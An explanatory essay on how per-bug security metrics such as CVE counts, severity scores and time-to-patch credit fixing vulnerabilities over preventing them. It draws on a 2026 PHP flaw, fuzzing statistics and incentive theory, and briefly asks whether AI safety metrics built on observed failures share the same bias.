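# Fixed Bugs and Prevented Bugs: How Security Metrics Shape Investment, and Whether AI Safety Metrics Share the Bias

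## What software security counts and what it leaves out

Software security is the work of keeping attackers from making programs do things their owners did not intend. A flaw that lets an attacker do this is a *vulnerability*, and any large program has some. Organisations that write and run software track this work mainly by counting how many vulnerabilities people find, how many of those get fixed, and how many days a fix takes. These are *per-bug metrics* because each is based on individual vulnerabilities that somebody discovered, so they don't count vulnerabilities that were prevented. An engineer who moves a project to a safer programming language may prevent a hundred vulnerabilities, but cannot list them the way a colleague can list forty fixes and their dates.

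If budgets and promotions depend on the numbers, this difference could shift money and talent towards repair. Developers of AI systems may face a similar problem, because many of their safety metrics also count failures, such as harmful answers from a model or known tricks that still get round its safeguards.

### What gets a number

Most public counts rest on the list of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), an international catalogue of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Each entry, also called "a CVE", has an identifier such as CVE-2026-109618. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a flaw qualifies only if somebody could exploit it to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Two flaws should get separate identifiers if developers could fix them independently, but should share one if that is unclear. Identifiers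 are assigned to vulnerabilities rather than fixes, so a flaw should get one even if no fix exists. The organisations that assign identifiers are often software makers, who have the first right to assign them for flaws in their own products, though a higher body in the programme can step in if they decline.

The CVE list excludes some security work by design. Under its rules, a condition with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability, and a product that was never publicly available should not receive CVEs, so a flaw that a developer catches before the first release normally leaves no entry. Changes to features can also go unrecorded. In Dark Reading's *Security Lessons From My Stock Broker*, a security engineer who helped start the CVE list gave the example of Autorun, the Windows feature that launched programs from an inserted disc or memory stick. Attackers exploited it and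 Microsoft changed it, but no CVE recorded the change because Autorun was a feature working as intended. The current rules are somewhat broader, and an insecure default setting can now qualify.

A *patch*, or fix, is a change to a program that removes a vulnerability. A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities. A *severity score* rates a vulnerability from 0 to 10, based on how much harm exploiting it would cause and how easily an attacker could do so. Scores of 9.0 and above are "critical". The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) states in *Vulnerability Metrics* that the score measures severity, not risk. For example, a vulnerability scored 9.8 in a program that few people run may matter less than one scored 6 in a widely used program.

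### One bug, from first sign to installed fix

CVE-2026-109618 is a flaw in PHP, the programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. PHP limits how much memory a single request can use. If a request reached that limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave internal data half-prepared and later treat it as valid, which corrupted memory. On some common setups, an attacker could use this to run code on the server without logging in.

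*A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities*, by Calif, the security firm that reported the bug, begins the bug's history with a related memory-limit flaw in 2004 and a harmless-looking bug report in 2020. In 2024 PHP had its first external security audit in years. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a core developer found the first signs of the problem while fixing another issue from the audit. The security team drafted several competing solutions, but each would have broken compatibility, opened a new way to crash servers, or forced changes on many third-party extensions, and nobody knew of a working attack. The work stalled and restarted for months. Calif says the bug stayed because nobody had proved it could be exploited. Up to this point it had no CVE, severity score or official report date.

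Calif reported a working attack on 11 August 2026, and most dashboards start timing from a report like this. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported a further line of attack on 24 August. The three reports became one CVE because they shared an underlying fault. (Between 1 July and mid-October the PHP team published 15 CVEs and also spent time on more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.) A project that runs a bounty would record a payment at about this stage. The fault then received two severity scores. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists 9.2 from PHP and 10.0 from watchTowr, an outside security firm.

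The developers planned a coordinated release, but on 20 October, two days ahead of it, the identifiers leaked. PHP shipped the fix the next day. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) has the sequence to the minute, with the CVE records appearing at 13:34 UTC and the fix 26 minutes later. *Time-to-patch*, the usual measure of speed, therefore has several possible values for this one bug:

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time-to-patch |
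|---|---|---|
| First signs, after the 2024 audit | Release of the fix | Roughly two years |
| Calif's report, 11 August 2026 | Release of the fix | 71 days |
| Leak of the identifiers, 20 October | Release of the fix | About 23 hours |
| Publication of the CVE records, 21 October | Release of the fix | 26 minutes |
| Release of the fix | Update of a particular server | Different for every server |

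The 71 days is the conventional figure. It leaves out the long stall, which the PHP Foundation itself calls a structural failure.

The last row of the table is a separate measurement, usually taken by people other than those who wrote the fix. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* counts servers that ran an affected version in one scan and a fixed version in a later one. Many servers may never move to a fixed version, because PHP issued official fixes only for version 8.2 and later. Cran (2026), in *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619*, estimated that about three in four PHP services that disclose their version run something older. Patches exist for some of those older versions, but operators have to get them from outside PHP's official releases.

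Impressive figures for both stages can still miss what matters most to the people under attack. In April 2026 the makers of cPanel, a control panel for web hosting, fixed a critical login flaw. According to cPanel's *CVE-2026-41940*, the company released updates about 28 hours after confirming a reproducible report, and over 98% of servers later ran an updated version. But webhosting.today's *the cpanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026) reported that one hosting company had seen exploitation attempts from 23 February, about 64 days before any advisory. cPanel's figures aren't wrong, but they leave out these earlier attempts because measurement starts when the defenders learn of the bug.

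If the PHP team had settled on one of its designs in 2024, there would have been no August report, no 9.2 score and no emergency release. There would probably have been no CVE either, since nobody could yet show a security impact. The developers would have had to defend a disruptive change against complaints from maintainers of broken extensions, with no evidence that it had averted anything. The October repair faced some of the same difficulty, even with two critical scores attached. CrowdSec saw 1,187 addresses attempt the attack in five days but no mass exploitation, and by December *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) was asking whether the industry had overreacted.

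Fixing a flaw can lead to more fixes if the attack route stays open. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 23 November 2026) describes a new PHP flaw that gave attackers the same route they had through PHP2Shell. A team that fixes both flaws can count two fixes, whereas a redesign that closed the route would have left it with one or none.

### Preventing a whole class

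A *vulnerability class* is a group of vulnerabilities with the same kind of cause. Memory errors are the best-known class, and the second bug in PHP's October release, CVE-2026-109619, is a typical example. It is a *use-after-free*, which happens when a program frees a piece of memory but later uses the old address, reading or overwriting whatever is now stored there. In PHP's case, a fatal error at the wrong point could leave internal state pointing at memory from a previous visitor's request, and a later request could then use that memory.

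PHP's developers wrote its engine in C, in which programmers must keep track of such addresses by hand. *Memory-safe* languages handle this for the programmer. Java and Go do not reclaim memory while any part of the program can still reach it, and Rust's compiler rejects any program in which an address might outlive the memory it points to. A use-after-free of this kind therefore cannot occur outside code that a programmer marks as unsafe. These languages also prevent *buffer overflows* by checking that a program stays inside the block of memory it is reading or writing. The Internet Society's *Memory Safety* (2023) illustrates this type of error with Heartbleed, a flaw that exposed private data across a wide range of websites.

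Here, *prevention* means a change of language, interface or design after which a vulnerability, or its entire class, does not arise. It differs from finding bugs sooner or fixing them faster. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has pressed for prevention, and its *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls memory-safe languages the most comprehensive mitigation for memory-related vulnerabilities. In *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps*, CISA and its partner agencies attribute two-thirds of reported vulnerabilities in memory-unsafe languages to memory errors.

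A memory-safe language does not prevent a faulty login check like cPanel's, and not all software can be moved to one. ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?* reports that the agencies accept that switching is not always possible for legacy systems and existing codebases. Prevention from the outset is also hard to show in the form officials request. CISA and FBI's *Secure by Design Alert* (2025) urges manufacturers to stop introducing buffer overflows, and tells executives to have their teams document past ones and describe how they are eliminating the class. A company with a long history of overflows can easily document them, while one that chose a safe language at the outset has nothing to report in that part of the document.

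### Two teams

A made-up example shows how far security metrics can diverge from the state of the code. Teams A and B each add 100,000 lines to a product in a year. Team A works in the usual way and creates 100 vulnerabilities, one per thousand lines. It finds and fixes 40 of them. Team B uses a memory-safe language and interfaces that are hard to misuse. It creates only three vulnerabilities and fixes two. Time-to-patch, measured from report to release, is at most 20 days for each of Team A's fixes and 30 days for each of Team B's.

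| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| **On the dashboard** | | |
| Vulnerabilities fixed | 40 | 2 |
| Average time-to-patch | 20 days | 30 days |
| **Not on the dashboard** | | |
| Vulnerabilities created | 100 | 3 |
| Vulnerabilities remaining | 60 | 1 |

A's code still has 60 vulnerabilities and B's has one, but a manager who saw only the upper half of the table would rank A first on both measures, because A made twenty times as many fixes and was ten days faster on average. B's average might be slower because of its careful design, if the flaws that survive such design are harder to fix.

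Whether A or B looks better depends on how the manager reads the dashboard. B looks better if the manager multiplies fixes by the days users waited for them, because A's users spent 800 vulnerability-days waiting for fixes to already reported bugs and B's users spent 60. B also looks better if the manager takes a high count as a sign of bad code, as people do when they compare the totals of two operating systems. But a team that stopped looking for bugs would look better still on either reading, because a count of fixes is not a count of vulnerabilities, as *Stop Using Vulnerability Counts to Measure Software Security* argues in Communications of the ACM. So the bias against prevention appears when an organisation rewards fixes as output. An organisation that treats fixes as an embarrassment instead gives its teams a reason not to look for bugs or report them.

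The example also leaves out cost and the likelihood of attack. A's approach could have been the better use of the money if B's method had doubled the time it took to build the product, or if attackers were never likely to find A's remaining 60 bugs. The fact that fixed bugs are easier to see than prevented ones does not by itself prove that anyone invested badly.

### The claims

The *legibility gap* is the difference between how easily people can record and credit a fix and how easily they can record and credit prevention. The most modest claim is that this gap exists, because prevention is harder to observe than repair, and the PHP case already lends that some support. A stronger claim is that the gap caused organisations to invest less in prevention than they would have with better information. The most speculative claim is that the same pattern extends to AI, where safety metrics built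 on observed failures favour patching those failures over training or designing models to avoid the whole type of failure.

Each kind of evidence can answer only part of the question. Theory can show when a count of found bugs would mislead and when rewarding that count would draw effort away from prevention, but not how often those conditions occur in real organisations. Experiments can hold the outcome fixed and test whether people give less credit to someone who prevented a problem than to someone who solved it, but a volunteer judging a short story is in a different position from a company setting a budget. Surveys and official records can document what organisations measured and what they paid for, but will seldom show whether the measurements caused the spending. Deployed systems can show whether prevention works at scale. In Google's Android, for example, memory vulnerabilities fell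 after developers began writing new code in memory-safe languages. The nearest equivalent for AI is an experiment that trains one model on narrow fixes and another on something broader, then tests both on failures that were not in either model's training.

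## Theory: what a count of found bugs can and cannot show

A count of found bugs depends on how many bugs a program had, how hard people searched and how easy the bugs were to spot. A simple model keeps these apart. Let N be the *undiscovered stock*, the vulnerabilities in a program that nobody has reported when a search begins. Let E be the *search effort*, in hours, money or tool runs, and let d be the rate at which a unit of effort exposes any one bug. If d is constant and the same for every bug, a given bug escapes the whole search with probability e^(−dE), so on average

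bugs found = N(1 − e^(−dE))

The term in brackets is the share of the stock that the searchers have found. It starts at zero and approaches one as they keep looking. A dashboard has only the total on the left, and very different programs can produce the same total:

| Stock at the start | Share found | Value of dE | Bugs found | Bugs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Almost 100% | 5 or more | 20 | 0 |
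| 40 | 50% | 0.69 | 20 | 20 |
| 200 | 10% | 0.11 | 20 | 180 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.02 | 20 | 980 |

If the bugs are equally easy to find, the program that started with 20 has been searched about 250 times as much as the one that started with 1,000.

The value of the 20 fixes also depends on how many vulnerabilities each program had. They removed every vulnerability from one program but only one in fifty from the other. *Curves of Error* (Geer, 2019) describes whether vulnerabilities are sparse as a foundational question and credits it to the security writer Bruce Schneier. If they are sparse, a company can reasonably spend its money on finding and fixing them. If they are not, its engineers will keep fixing bugs in the same code for as long as anyone looks, and a change that removes a whole class of bugs is more useful. A fix count doesn't show which case applies, so even an unbiased manager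 cannot use it alone to choose between repair and prevention.

A second search gives more information than the first total. If the searchers repeat the same effort, the model predicts that they will find no new bugs in the program that started with 20 and about 20 more in the program that started with 1,000. But this works only if all bugs are equally easy to find. Suppose the larger program has 20 easy bugs and 980 that current tools almost never expose. The second search will find almost nothing there either, and both programs will appear to have few bugs left. A better tool raises d for the 980, so bug reports rise sharply even though the code is no worse. This happened with the Firefox browser in 2026, when AI tools were added to the search.

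Duplicate reports are another clue to how many bugs remain undiscovered. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) applies to software the formulas ecologists use to estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited sample. One formula estimates the number of unseen species as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. If f₂ is zero, the estimate is f₁(f₁ − 1)/2. Applied to bug reports, if people reported 20 bugs once each, the estimate would be 190 undiscovered bugs. If only one of the 20 had a single report, two had two reports and the rest had more, the estimate would be 0.25.

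Security teams usually treat duplicate reports as wasted time, and the CVE list merges them into one entry, so dashboards rarely show them. Duplicates also give only a rough estimate of how many bugs remain. The estimate could be 190 when the true number is 980. Researchers who all use the same tools will keep reporting the same bugs, which makes it look as if none are left to find when there are more.

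### The case against fix counts

Andrew Meneely and Brandon Keller built their September 2025 column in Communications of the ACM on this ambiguity. They compare a vulnerability fix to a mouse in a trap. A householder who catches a mouse learns that the house had mice and that the trap works, and has one fewer mouse. An empty trap could mean there are no mice or the householder used the wrong bait. In the model's terms, the householder wants to know N, but the catch depends on N, d and E together.

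They also ask readers to choose between two aircraft after a short meeting with each mechanic. One mechanic wears a suit, describes a 1,000-point checklist and has found no problems. The other has grease under her fingernails and ten years of records of what she fixed, how she found it and what her team changed to prevent a recurrence. Most people would probably choose her plane. But the example is a little loaded, because her records contain much more than a number of fixes. The choice would be much harder for someone who knew only that one plane had needed 200 repairs and the other none, and a manager with a dashboard is closer to that position.

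Meneely and Keller also describe a feedback loop in research. Academics cite the thousands of SQL injection flaws already fixed (these let an attacker slip commands into a database query) to justify another tool for finding SQL injection. The new tool finds more of these flaws, and other types get less attention. The column gives no figures for this, but it would follow from the model if d rose for one class and stayed low for the rest.

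Search effort depends on people too. Meneely and Keller describe asking a developer at a workshop what it would have taken for someone on the team to find a particular past flaw in Tomcat, a widely used web server. The developer answered that someone would have had to leave an endless task list, persuade colleagues that the problem was real and then persuade management to pay for a new release. The developer could not imagine anyone in the organisation doing so. A low count from such a team mostly reflects low E. A rejoinder two months later, Communications of the ACM's *Vulnerability Counts* (2025), pointed out that the argument against counts was not new.

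One older objection would hold even if searchers found every bug. *Mostly sunny with a chance of cyber* (Flater, 2016), a talk at a workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies measurement theory to counts of flaws. Five kilograms is five times one kilogram because mass has a unit. Vulnerability has no such unit, so a program with two known flaws isn't twice as vulnerable as a program with one. In Flater's view, any count above zero means only that someone should fix the flaws.

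Measurement theory separates scales that only rank things from scales on which ratios make sense. NIST gives the example of the Mohs hardness scale, where diamond scores 10 and corundum 9 although diamond is four times as hard. Severity scores seem more like the Mohs scale than like kilograms, so an average severity is hard to interpret. Ratios do make sense for time-to-patch, since 40 days is twice 20 days, but it measures how fast people repair known bugs and cannot be converted into a measure of the bugs that remain. Flater (2018) argued in *Bad security metrics* that simple checks like this let an organisation discard a weak metric before spending much on it.

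Flater suggested that the best available predictors of unknown vulnerabilities may be a program's size, its complexity and how easily outsiders can analyse it. A team can measure all three before anyone finds a bug, so it could demonstrate progress when it made its code smaller and simpler. Flater added that such indicators are hypotheses until somebody tests them against outcomes.

### Type recidivism

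Meneely and Keller would use the same vulnerability data to measure whether a project repeats its mistakes. Their *type recidivism* is the share of a project's reported vulnerabilities that are of a type it has had before. A team that patches one integer overflow after another without reviewing how its code handles integers would score high, and should score lower if it changes the design after the first overflow.

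In an invented example, a project had buffer overflows and script injections in earlier years. The table shows its reports for the current year if it had carried on as before and if it had moved to a memory-safe language.

| | Carried on as before | Moved to a memory-safe language |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflows | 12 | 0 |
| Script injections | 6 | 6 |
| Reports of types new to the project | 2 | 2 |
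| All reports | 20 | 8 |
| Type recidivism | 18/20 = 90% | 6/8 = 75% |

A dashboard that rewards fixes shows the move as a drop in output from 20 fixes to 8. Type recidivism improves by 15 percentage points, so the team gets some credit for prevention, but less than one might expect for eliminating 60% of its vulnerabilities.

The score depends heavily on the labels. If the project filed all these bugs under one broad heading such as "input handling", every report would be a repeat and the score would be 100% in both versions. If it split script injection into narrow subtypes that it had never recorded, the second version could score 0% with the same bugs. Meneely and Keller suggest taking the types from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of flaw types. That would make labels more consistent, but the catalogue has both broad and narrow categories, so somebody still has to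 choose between them.

Small projects have a different problem because they receive few reports. With two reports in a year, the score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and relabelling one bug moves it by 50 percentage points. The careful team in the earlier example had only two fixes, so its score would be close to meaningless. With no reports, the score is undefined. Meneely and Keller consider this an advantage because a lack of reports can no longer be mistaken for security, but it also means that a team whose prevention worked perfectly gets no score.

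The measure also tends to rise as a project gets older. Over a project's history, the first report of each type is new and every later one is a repeat, so type recidivism equals one minus the ratio of types to reports. A project with 10 reports of 8 types scores 20%. If people keep searching until it has 100 reports of 20 types, it scores 80%, even if its developers have become more careful. Old and heavily searched projects will tend to look bad, which is much the same unfairness that Meneely and Keller object to in fix counts. Comparing projects at equal numbers of reports would reduce this unfairness. Keller's doctoral thesis (2026) presents measurements from 1,213 open-source projects, which should be enough to check how closely the scores follow the number of reports.

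### Why no observation shows that a system is secure

All these measures start from bugs that somebody found. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argued that a long period with no bugs and no attacks can never be conclusive evidence that prevention worked. If "secure" means that no attack will ever succeed, one successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no number of years without one can show that it is secure, because an attack may still succeed later.

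Nobody can ever observe that a system is secure, so nobody can produce a counterexample to the claim that a security measure is necessary. That claim means that every system without the measure is insecure, and a counterexample would have to be a secure system that lacks it. Herley mentions using a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but this doesn't refute the claim that such passwords are insecure.

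Security rules therefore pile up, since a new attack can justify adding one but no observation can justify dropping one. Herley's main examples are password rules, such as using a different password for every account. Someone who did this for 100 accounts, with random passwords of moderate strength, would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, which is about as hard as memorising the first 1,362 digits of π.

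The more modest claim that X improves security is not much easier to refute. If people with and without X fare equally well, a supporter can reply that X is a second line of defence, like lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers until a ship sinks. And if an attack hits one user in a million each year, somebody would have to follow millions of users for several years to detect the benefit of even a useful measure.

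Herley's argument implies that the failures of prevention can be invisible, just as its supporters often complain that its successes are. Suppose a company requires a design review before every release, and the reviews achieve nothing. Managers can still credit the reviews for each year without a breach, and after a breach they can conclude that the reviews were not strict enough. A failed patch is easier to detect, because anyone can rerun the original attack and see whether it still works. But whether a patch averted any harm is as uncertain as it is for prevention, since attackers might never have used the flaw.

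Herley's argument leaves some claims about prevention testable. A single successful attack can refute the claim that a measure is sufficient, and it is also possible to test whether a measure improves a stated outcome under stated conditions. Evidence cannot refute "No system is secure without a memory-safe language," but data from deployed software can bear on "Over three years, new Rust code will have fewer memory vulnerabilities per million lines than new C++ code that the same people test in the same way." This second claim is narrower because it covers only memory vulnerabilities, and attackers may turn to other kinds of flaw. Flater pointed out that nobody had tested the common assumption that eliminating the top 10 or 25 types of attack would reduce the number of successful attacks.

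The line between testable and untestable claims is not always sharp. Herley and van Oorschot recall in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability famous, once called Darwin's theory untestable and later took it back. They still think people should say what evidence would prove them wrong, because doing so exposes vague claims and hidden assumptions.

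### What clean tests can show

Herley's argument is about an open-ended future and any possible attack. But if a tester fixes the kind of input and the number of uses, a clean record supports a numerical limit on the failure rate. If each trial fails independently with probability p, all n trials succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a clean run of n trials would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound and the shortcut the *rule of three*.

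After 3,000 clean trials, the bound is one failure per thousand uses. At that rate, a product would fail 10,000 times in ten million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests don't show it. The tester would need 30 million clean trials, drawn from the same mix of inputs that users will supply, to lower the bound to one expected failure in ten million uses.

Software testers can run that many trials with a *fuzzer*, a program that generates inputs automatically, runs them and watches for crashes. They can also learn from inputs that didn't crash, using a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. Suppose a tester has run n inputs and noted which path each one took through the program, and f₁ of the paths came up exactly once. If an input picked at random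 from the n had come last, it would have revealed a new path only if no other input had taken the same one. The chance of that is f₁/n, which is the *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next input will do something new. A crash that nobody has seen yet would be something new, so the estimate is also a rough ceiling on the chance that the next input exposes one, which Böhme calls the *residual risk*.

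*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this to libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many browsers use. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found no crashes, and 447 paths had come up exactly once. This gives an estimated chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would find a new path, or roughly one new path every minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, the estimate had fallen to about 8 in ten million, or one new path every 15 minutes. The fuzzer had still found no crashes after a week.

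For crashes alone, the rule of three would give a tighter limit than Good–Turing, about 5 in 100 million for 63.6 million independent inputs. The Good–Turing figure is higher because it covers all new paths, most of which are harmless. But it also shows how much of the program's behaviour the tests have yet to reach, so a tester can tell whether another day of fuzzing is likely to reveal anything. In practice, testers have often guessed. Böhme describes a company whose fuzzer helped certify the security of medical devices under a scheme that didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much residual risk was acceptable, so the individual researcher decided, mostly from experience.

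The estimate can be badly wrong in either direction. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the tester counts small pieces of code rather than whole paths. The 100th run enters a long, rarely visited part of the program, and the number of pieces seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives an estimated probability of 10.21, which is impossible. They suggest counting the runs that contain such pieces instead, which gives 0.03. In tests on eight real programs with independent inputs, this cut the typical error to about a fifth.

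Most modern fuzzers, though, do not generate independent inputs. They keep inputs that reach new code and build the next ones from them, so their chance of finding a given bug rises as they run. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) showed that the standard estimators greatly underestimate the risk for such fuzzers, and that an engineer might have to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer than they suggest. The available corrections are still crude. In Lee and Böhme's tests, one corrected estimator was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program, while others were typically between 10 and 100 times too high.

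### When an attacker chooses the inputs

Both the rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate describe inputs drawn at random from some source. They are a poor guide to attacks even if the attacker also draws at random. If n trials find no failures, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 3/n. If the true rate is that high, an attacker who tries another n random inputs from the same source has about a 95% chance of finding a failure. So a clean test does not rule out that someone with the same tool and budget will succeed.

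Attackers usually do better than chance. A program might misbehave for exactly one value of a 64-bit number. A tester trying random values at the speed of the libjpeg-turbo experiment would need about 400 million years to run as many trials as there are values, but an attacker who reads the code can supply the right value at the first attempt. The tester would correctly estimate a failure rate close to zero on random inputs, while the rate on the attacker's inputs is 100%. More random trials don't help, because they only improve the estimate for random inputs. The PHP flaw was similar. An ordinary request would rarely hit the memory limit at the wrong moment, but an attacker could arrange for it to happen.

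The estimates also cover only failures that the test can produce and recognise. A fuzzer that watches for memory errors won't notice an input that gives an ordinary user an administrator's powers. An Android fuzzer that cannot simulate a low battery will miss bugs that appear only when the battery is low. Böhme therefore limits the guarantee to attackers whose tools and resources are no better than the tester's. Real attackers can exceed that limit. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) describes how one person broke into Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge at the 2024 Pwn2Own hacking contest.

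An argument from a program's design can cover every input, including those an attacker picks, which random testing cannot do. If a compiler rejects all code that could use memory after freeing it, no input will trigger that error. This is a strong reason to prefer prevention, but the argument holds only if its assumptions are true. Böhme's example is seL4, the core of an operating system, for which researchers wrote about 200,000 lines of mathematical proof to cover 8,700 lines of code. The proof showed, among other things, that secrets could not leak between programs. Four years later, the Spectre attack showed that they could leak through tiny differences in processor timing, which the proof had left out.

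Böhme concludes that people should assume any large enough system has exploitable flaws, and should use each one they find to improve their defences as well as the program. Developers would patch the bug, work out why their proof, compiler or test missed it, correct that too, and look for the next counterexample. Finding and fixing bugs therefore helps improve prevention, and a team that cut back on it to concentrate on design would lose its best evidence of where the design is wrong. A fix count leaves out the correction to the proof, compiler or test, which is the part of the work that prevents the next bug.

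## Theory: how rewards move effort towards what is counted

A fix count that leaves out prevention does harm mainly when people's pay, promotion or budget depends on it. The standard economic model of this problem comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), in which an employer wants two things from a worker but can measure only one. One of the paper's examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure. The same concern applies to software security when fixes are counted and prevention is not.

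### Two tasks and one bonus

Suppose an engineer spends f hours a week fixing vulnerabilities and p hours preventing them. The employer can count fixes but cannot measure prevention, so the wage is

wage = β + α × (measured fixing)

where β is fixed pay and α is the bonus rate. The model makes two important assumptions about the engineer. An hour of fixing is exactly as tiring as an hour of prevention, so only the total f + p matters. And the engineer is content to work up to some limit, say 40 hours, without any bonus.

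If α is zero, the engineer works 40 hours and is willing to divide them however the employer asks, because the two tasks pay the same and are equally tiring. If α is above zero, an hour of fixing earns a bonus and an hour of prevention does not. Moving any hour from prevention to fixing then raises the engineer's pay without making the work more tiring, so the engineer stops doing prevention altogether. Even a tiny bonus has this effect. A larger bonus only increases how many hours beyond 40 the engineer is willing to work.

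The employer must therefore choose between a good mix of 40 hours and a longer week with nothing but fixing. In this invented example, the figures are the value of the work to the employer, in thousands of dollars:

| | First 20 hours | Next 20 hours | 10 hours of overtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Preventing | 12 | 4 | 1 |

Without a bonus, the employer can ask for 20 hours each of fixing and prevention, which are worth 22 in total. A bonus that brings in ten hours of overtime yields 50 hours of fixing, worth 15 before the cost of the bonus. The employer therefore does best to pay no bonus, even if the fix count is perfectly accurate. If the company were going to retire the product next year, however, prevention would be worth almost nothing. The employer would then want all 40 hours spent on fixing, worth 14, and should pay a bonus if the ten extra hours cost less than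 1.

Holmstrom and Milgrom proved more generally that an employer should pay no bonus on the measured task if the best split of the hours people would work without one is worth more than the most either task could yield alone, after subtracting the cost of the effort. Earlier models explained weak bonuses by workers' dislike of risk, since a noisy measure makes pay unpredictable, but this result holds even for workers who don't mind risk.

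Real engineers would probably not abandon prevention for a tiny bonus, because a day of design work can be a relief after a week of patching. Holmstrom and Milgrom also cover this case. If the fix count is accurate, their formula for the best bonus per hour of fixing reduces to

α = (value of one more hour of fixing) − k × (value of one more hour of prevention)

where k is the number of hours of prevention that each extra hour of fixing displaces. If an hour of fixing is worth $100 and an hour of prevention $150, the best bonus is $25 when k is one half and zero when k is two thirds. It can also exceed $100, because k is negative if fixing makes prevention less of an effort for the engineer. Someone who has just traced a bug to its cause may find the redesign easier, and paying for fixes would then encourage prevention too. It isn't enough for the two kinds of work to complement each other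 in the product, because k depends only on the engineer's own effort.

An employer who wants strong incentives for fixing can also split the job. In the model, the best arrangement gives the easily measured tasks to one worker, who earns large bonuses, and the rest to another on flatter pay. Bug bounties resemble this, since outsiders earn money per bug and are not expected to redesign the product. But Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that some tasks cannot be separated, such as producing output and keeping up its quality. A developer decides how safe a line of code will be while writing it, and no other team can take over that decision.

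The employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model knows what prevention is worth and avoids the harmful bonus, so the model does not predict that companies will neglect prevention. Holmstrom and Milgrom were trying to explain why fixed wages are so common. They cite evidence that electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents, when individual sales were hard to measure. This evidence fits the model but doesn't cover security teams. If metrics have drawn investment away from prevention, employers must have misjudged what they were losing and kept misjudging it.

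### The capability trap

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened*, described how such a mistake can last. Their theory grew out of two improvement programmes at a US carmaker, and they developed it through more than a dozen case studies in telecommunications, semiconductors, chemicals, oil, cars and recreational products. They discuss software only briefly, as in their example of an engineer who skips documentation to meet a deadline and then finds it harder to fix bugs later. Applying the theory to patching and redesign is therefore an analogy.

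In Repenning and Sterman's model, performance depends on how much time people spend working and on the capability of the process they use. Capability grows when people spend time improving the process and erodes when they don't. If performance falls short of what managers want, people can respond in several ways, which the model shows as feedback loops.

An invented example shows how the loops work. A security team has 100 hours a week, and its code contains 20 error-prone interfaces. Each interface produces one vulnerability report a week, and each report takes four hours to fix, so fixing takes 80 hours and leaves 20 for redesign. Replacing an interface takes 40 hours, so the team replaces one every two weeks. New features add error-prone interfaces at the same rate, so the number stays at 20.

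In the *work harder* loop, the team closes the gap with more effort. If it puts in 40 hours of overtime on patches, it clears ten old reports, but twenty new ones arrive the following week, as before.

If the team spends the same overtime on redesign, it is left with 19 bad interfaces and gets one fewer report in every later week. This is the *work smarter* loop, which is slower because people need time to find a root cause and test a solution, and some attempts fail. Repenning and Sterman put the delay at a few months for simple processes, such as the yield of a machine, and several years for complex ones, such as product development.

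The *reinvestment* loop amplifies whichever choice the team made. With 19 bad interfaces, patching takes 76 hours and leaves 24 for redesign, so the team removes bad interfaces slightly faster than new ones appear. Each removal frees more time, and after about seven months almost none are left. If the team starts with 21, patching takes 84 hours, new bad interfaces appear faster than the team can remove them, and after about four months it spends all its time on patches.

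The *shortcuts* loop is the most tempting, because it needs no overtime. Suppose the original team drops redesign for four weeks to clear a backlog. It fixes 25 vulnerabilities a week instead of 20, but two more bad interfaces appear in that time, and patching then needs 88 hours a week. The 12 hours left for redesign are too few to keep up with new bad interfaces, and within about ten weeks patching takes all the team's time. Repenning and Sterman call this the *capability trap*. The example deliberately puts the team at its tipping point. A team that began with 15 bad interfaces would have 17 after the same month of neglect and would recover.

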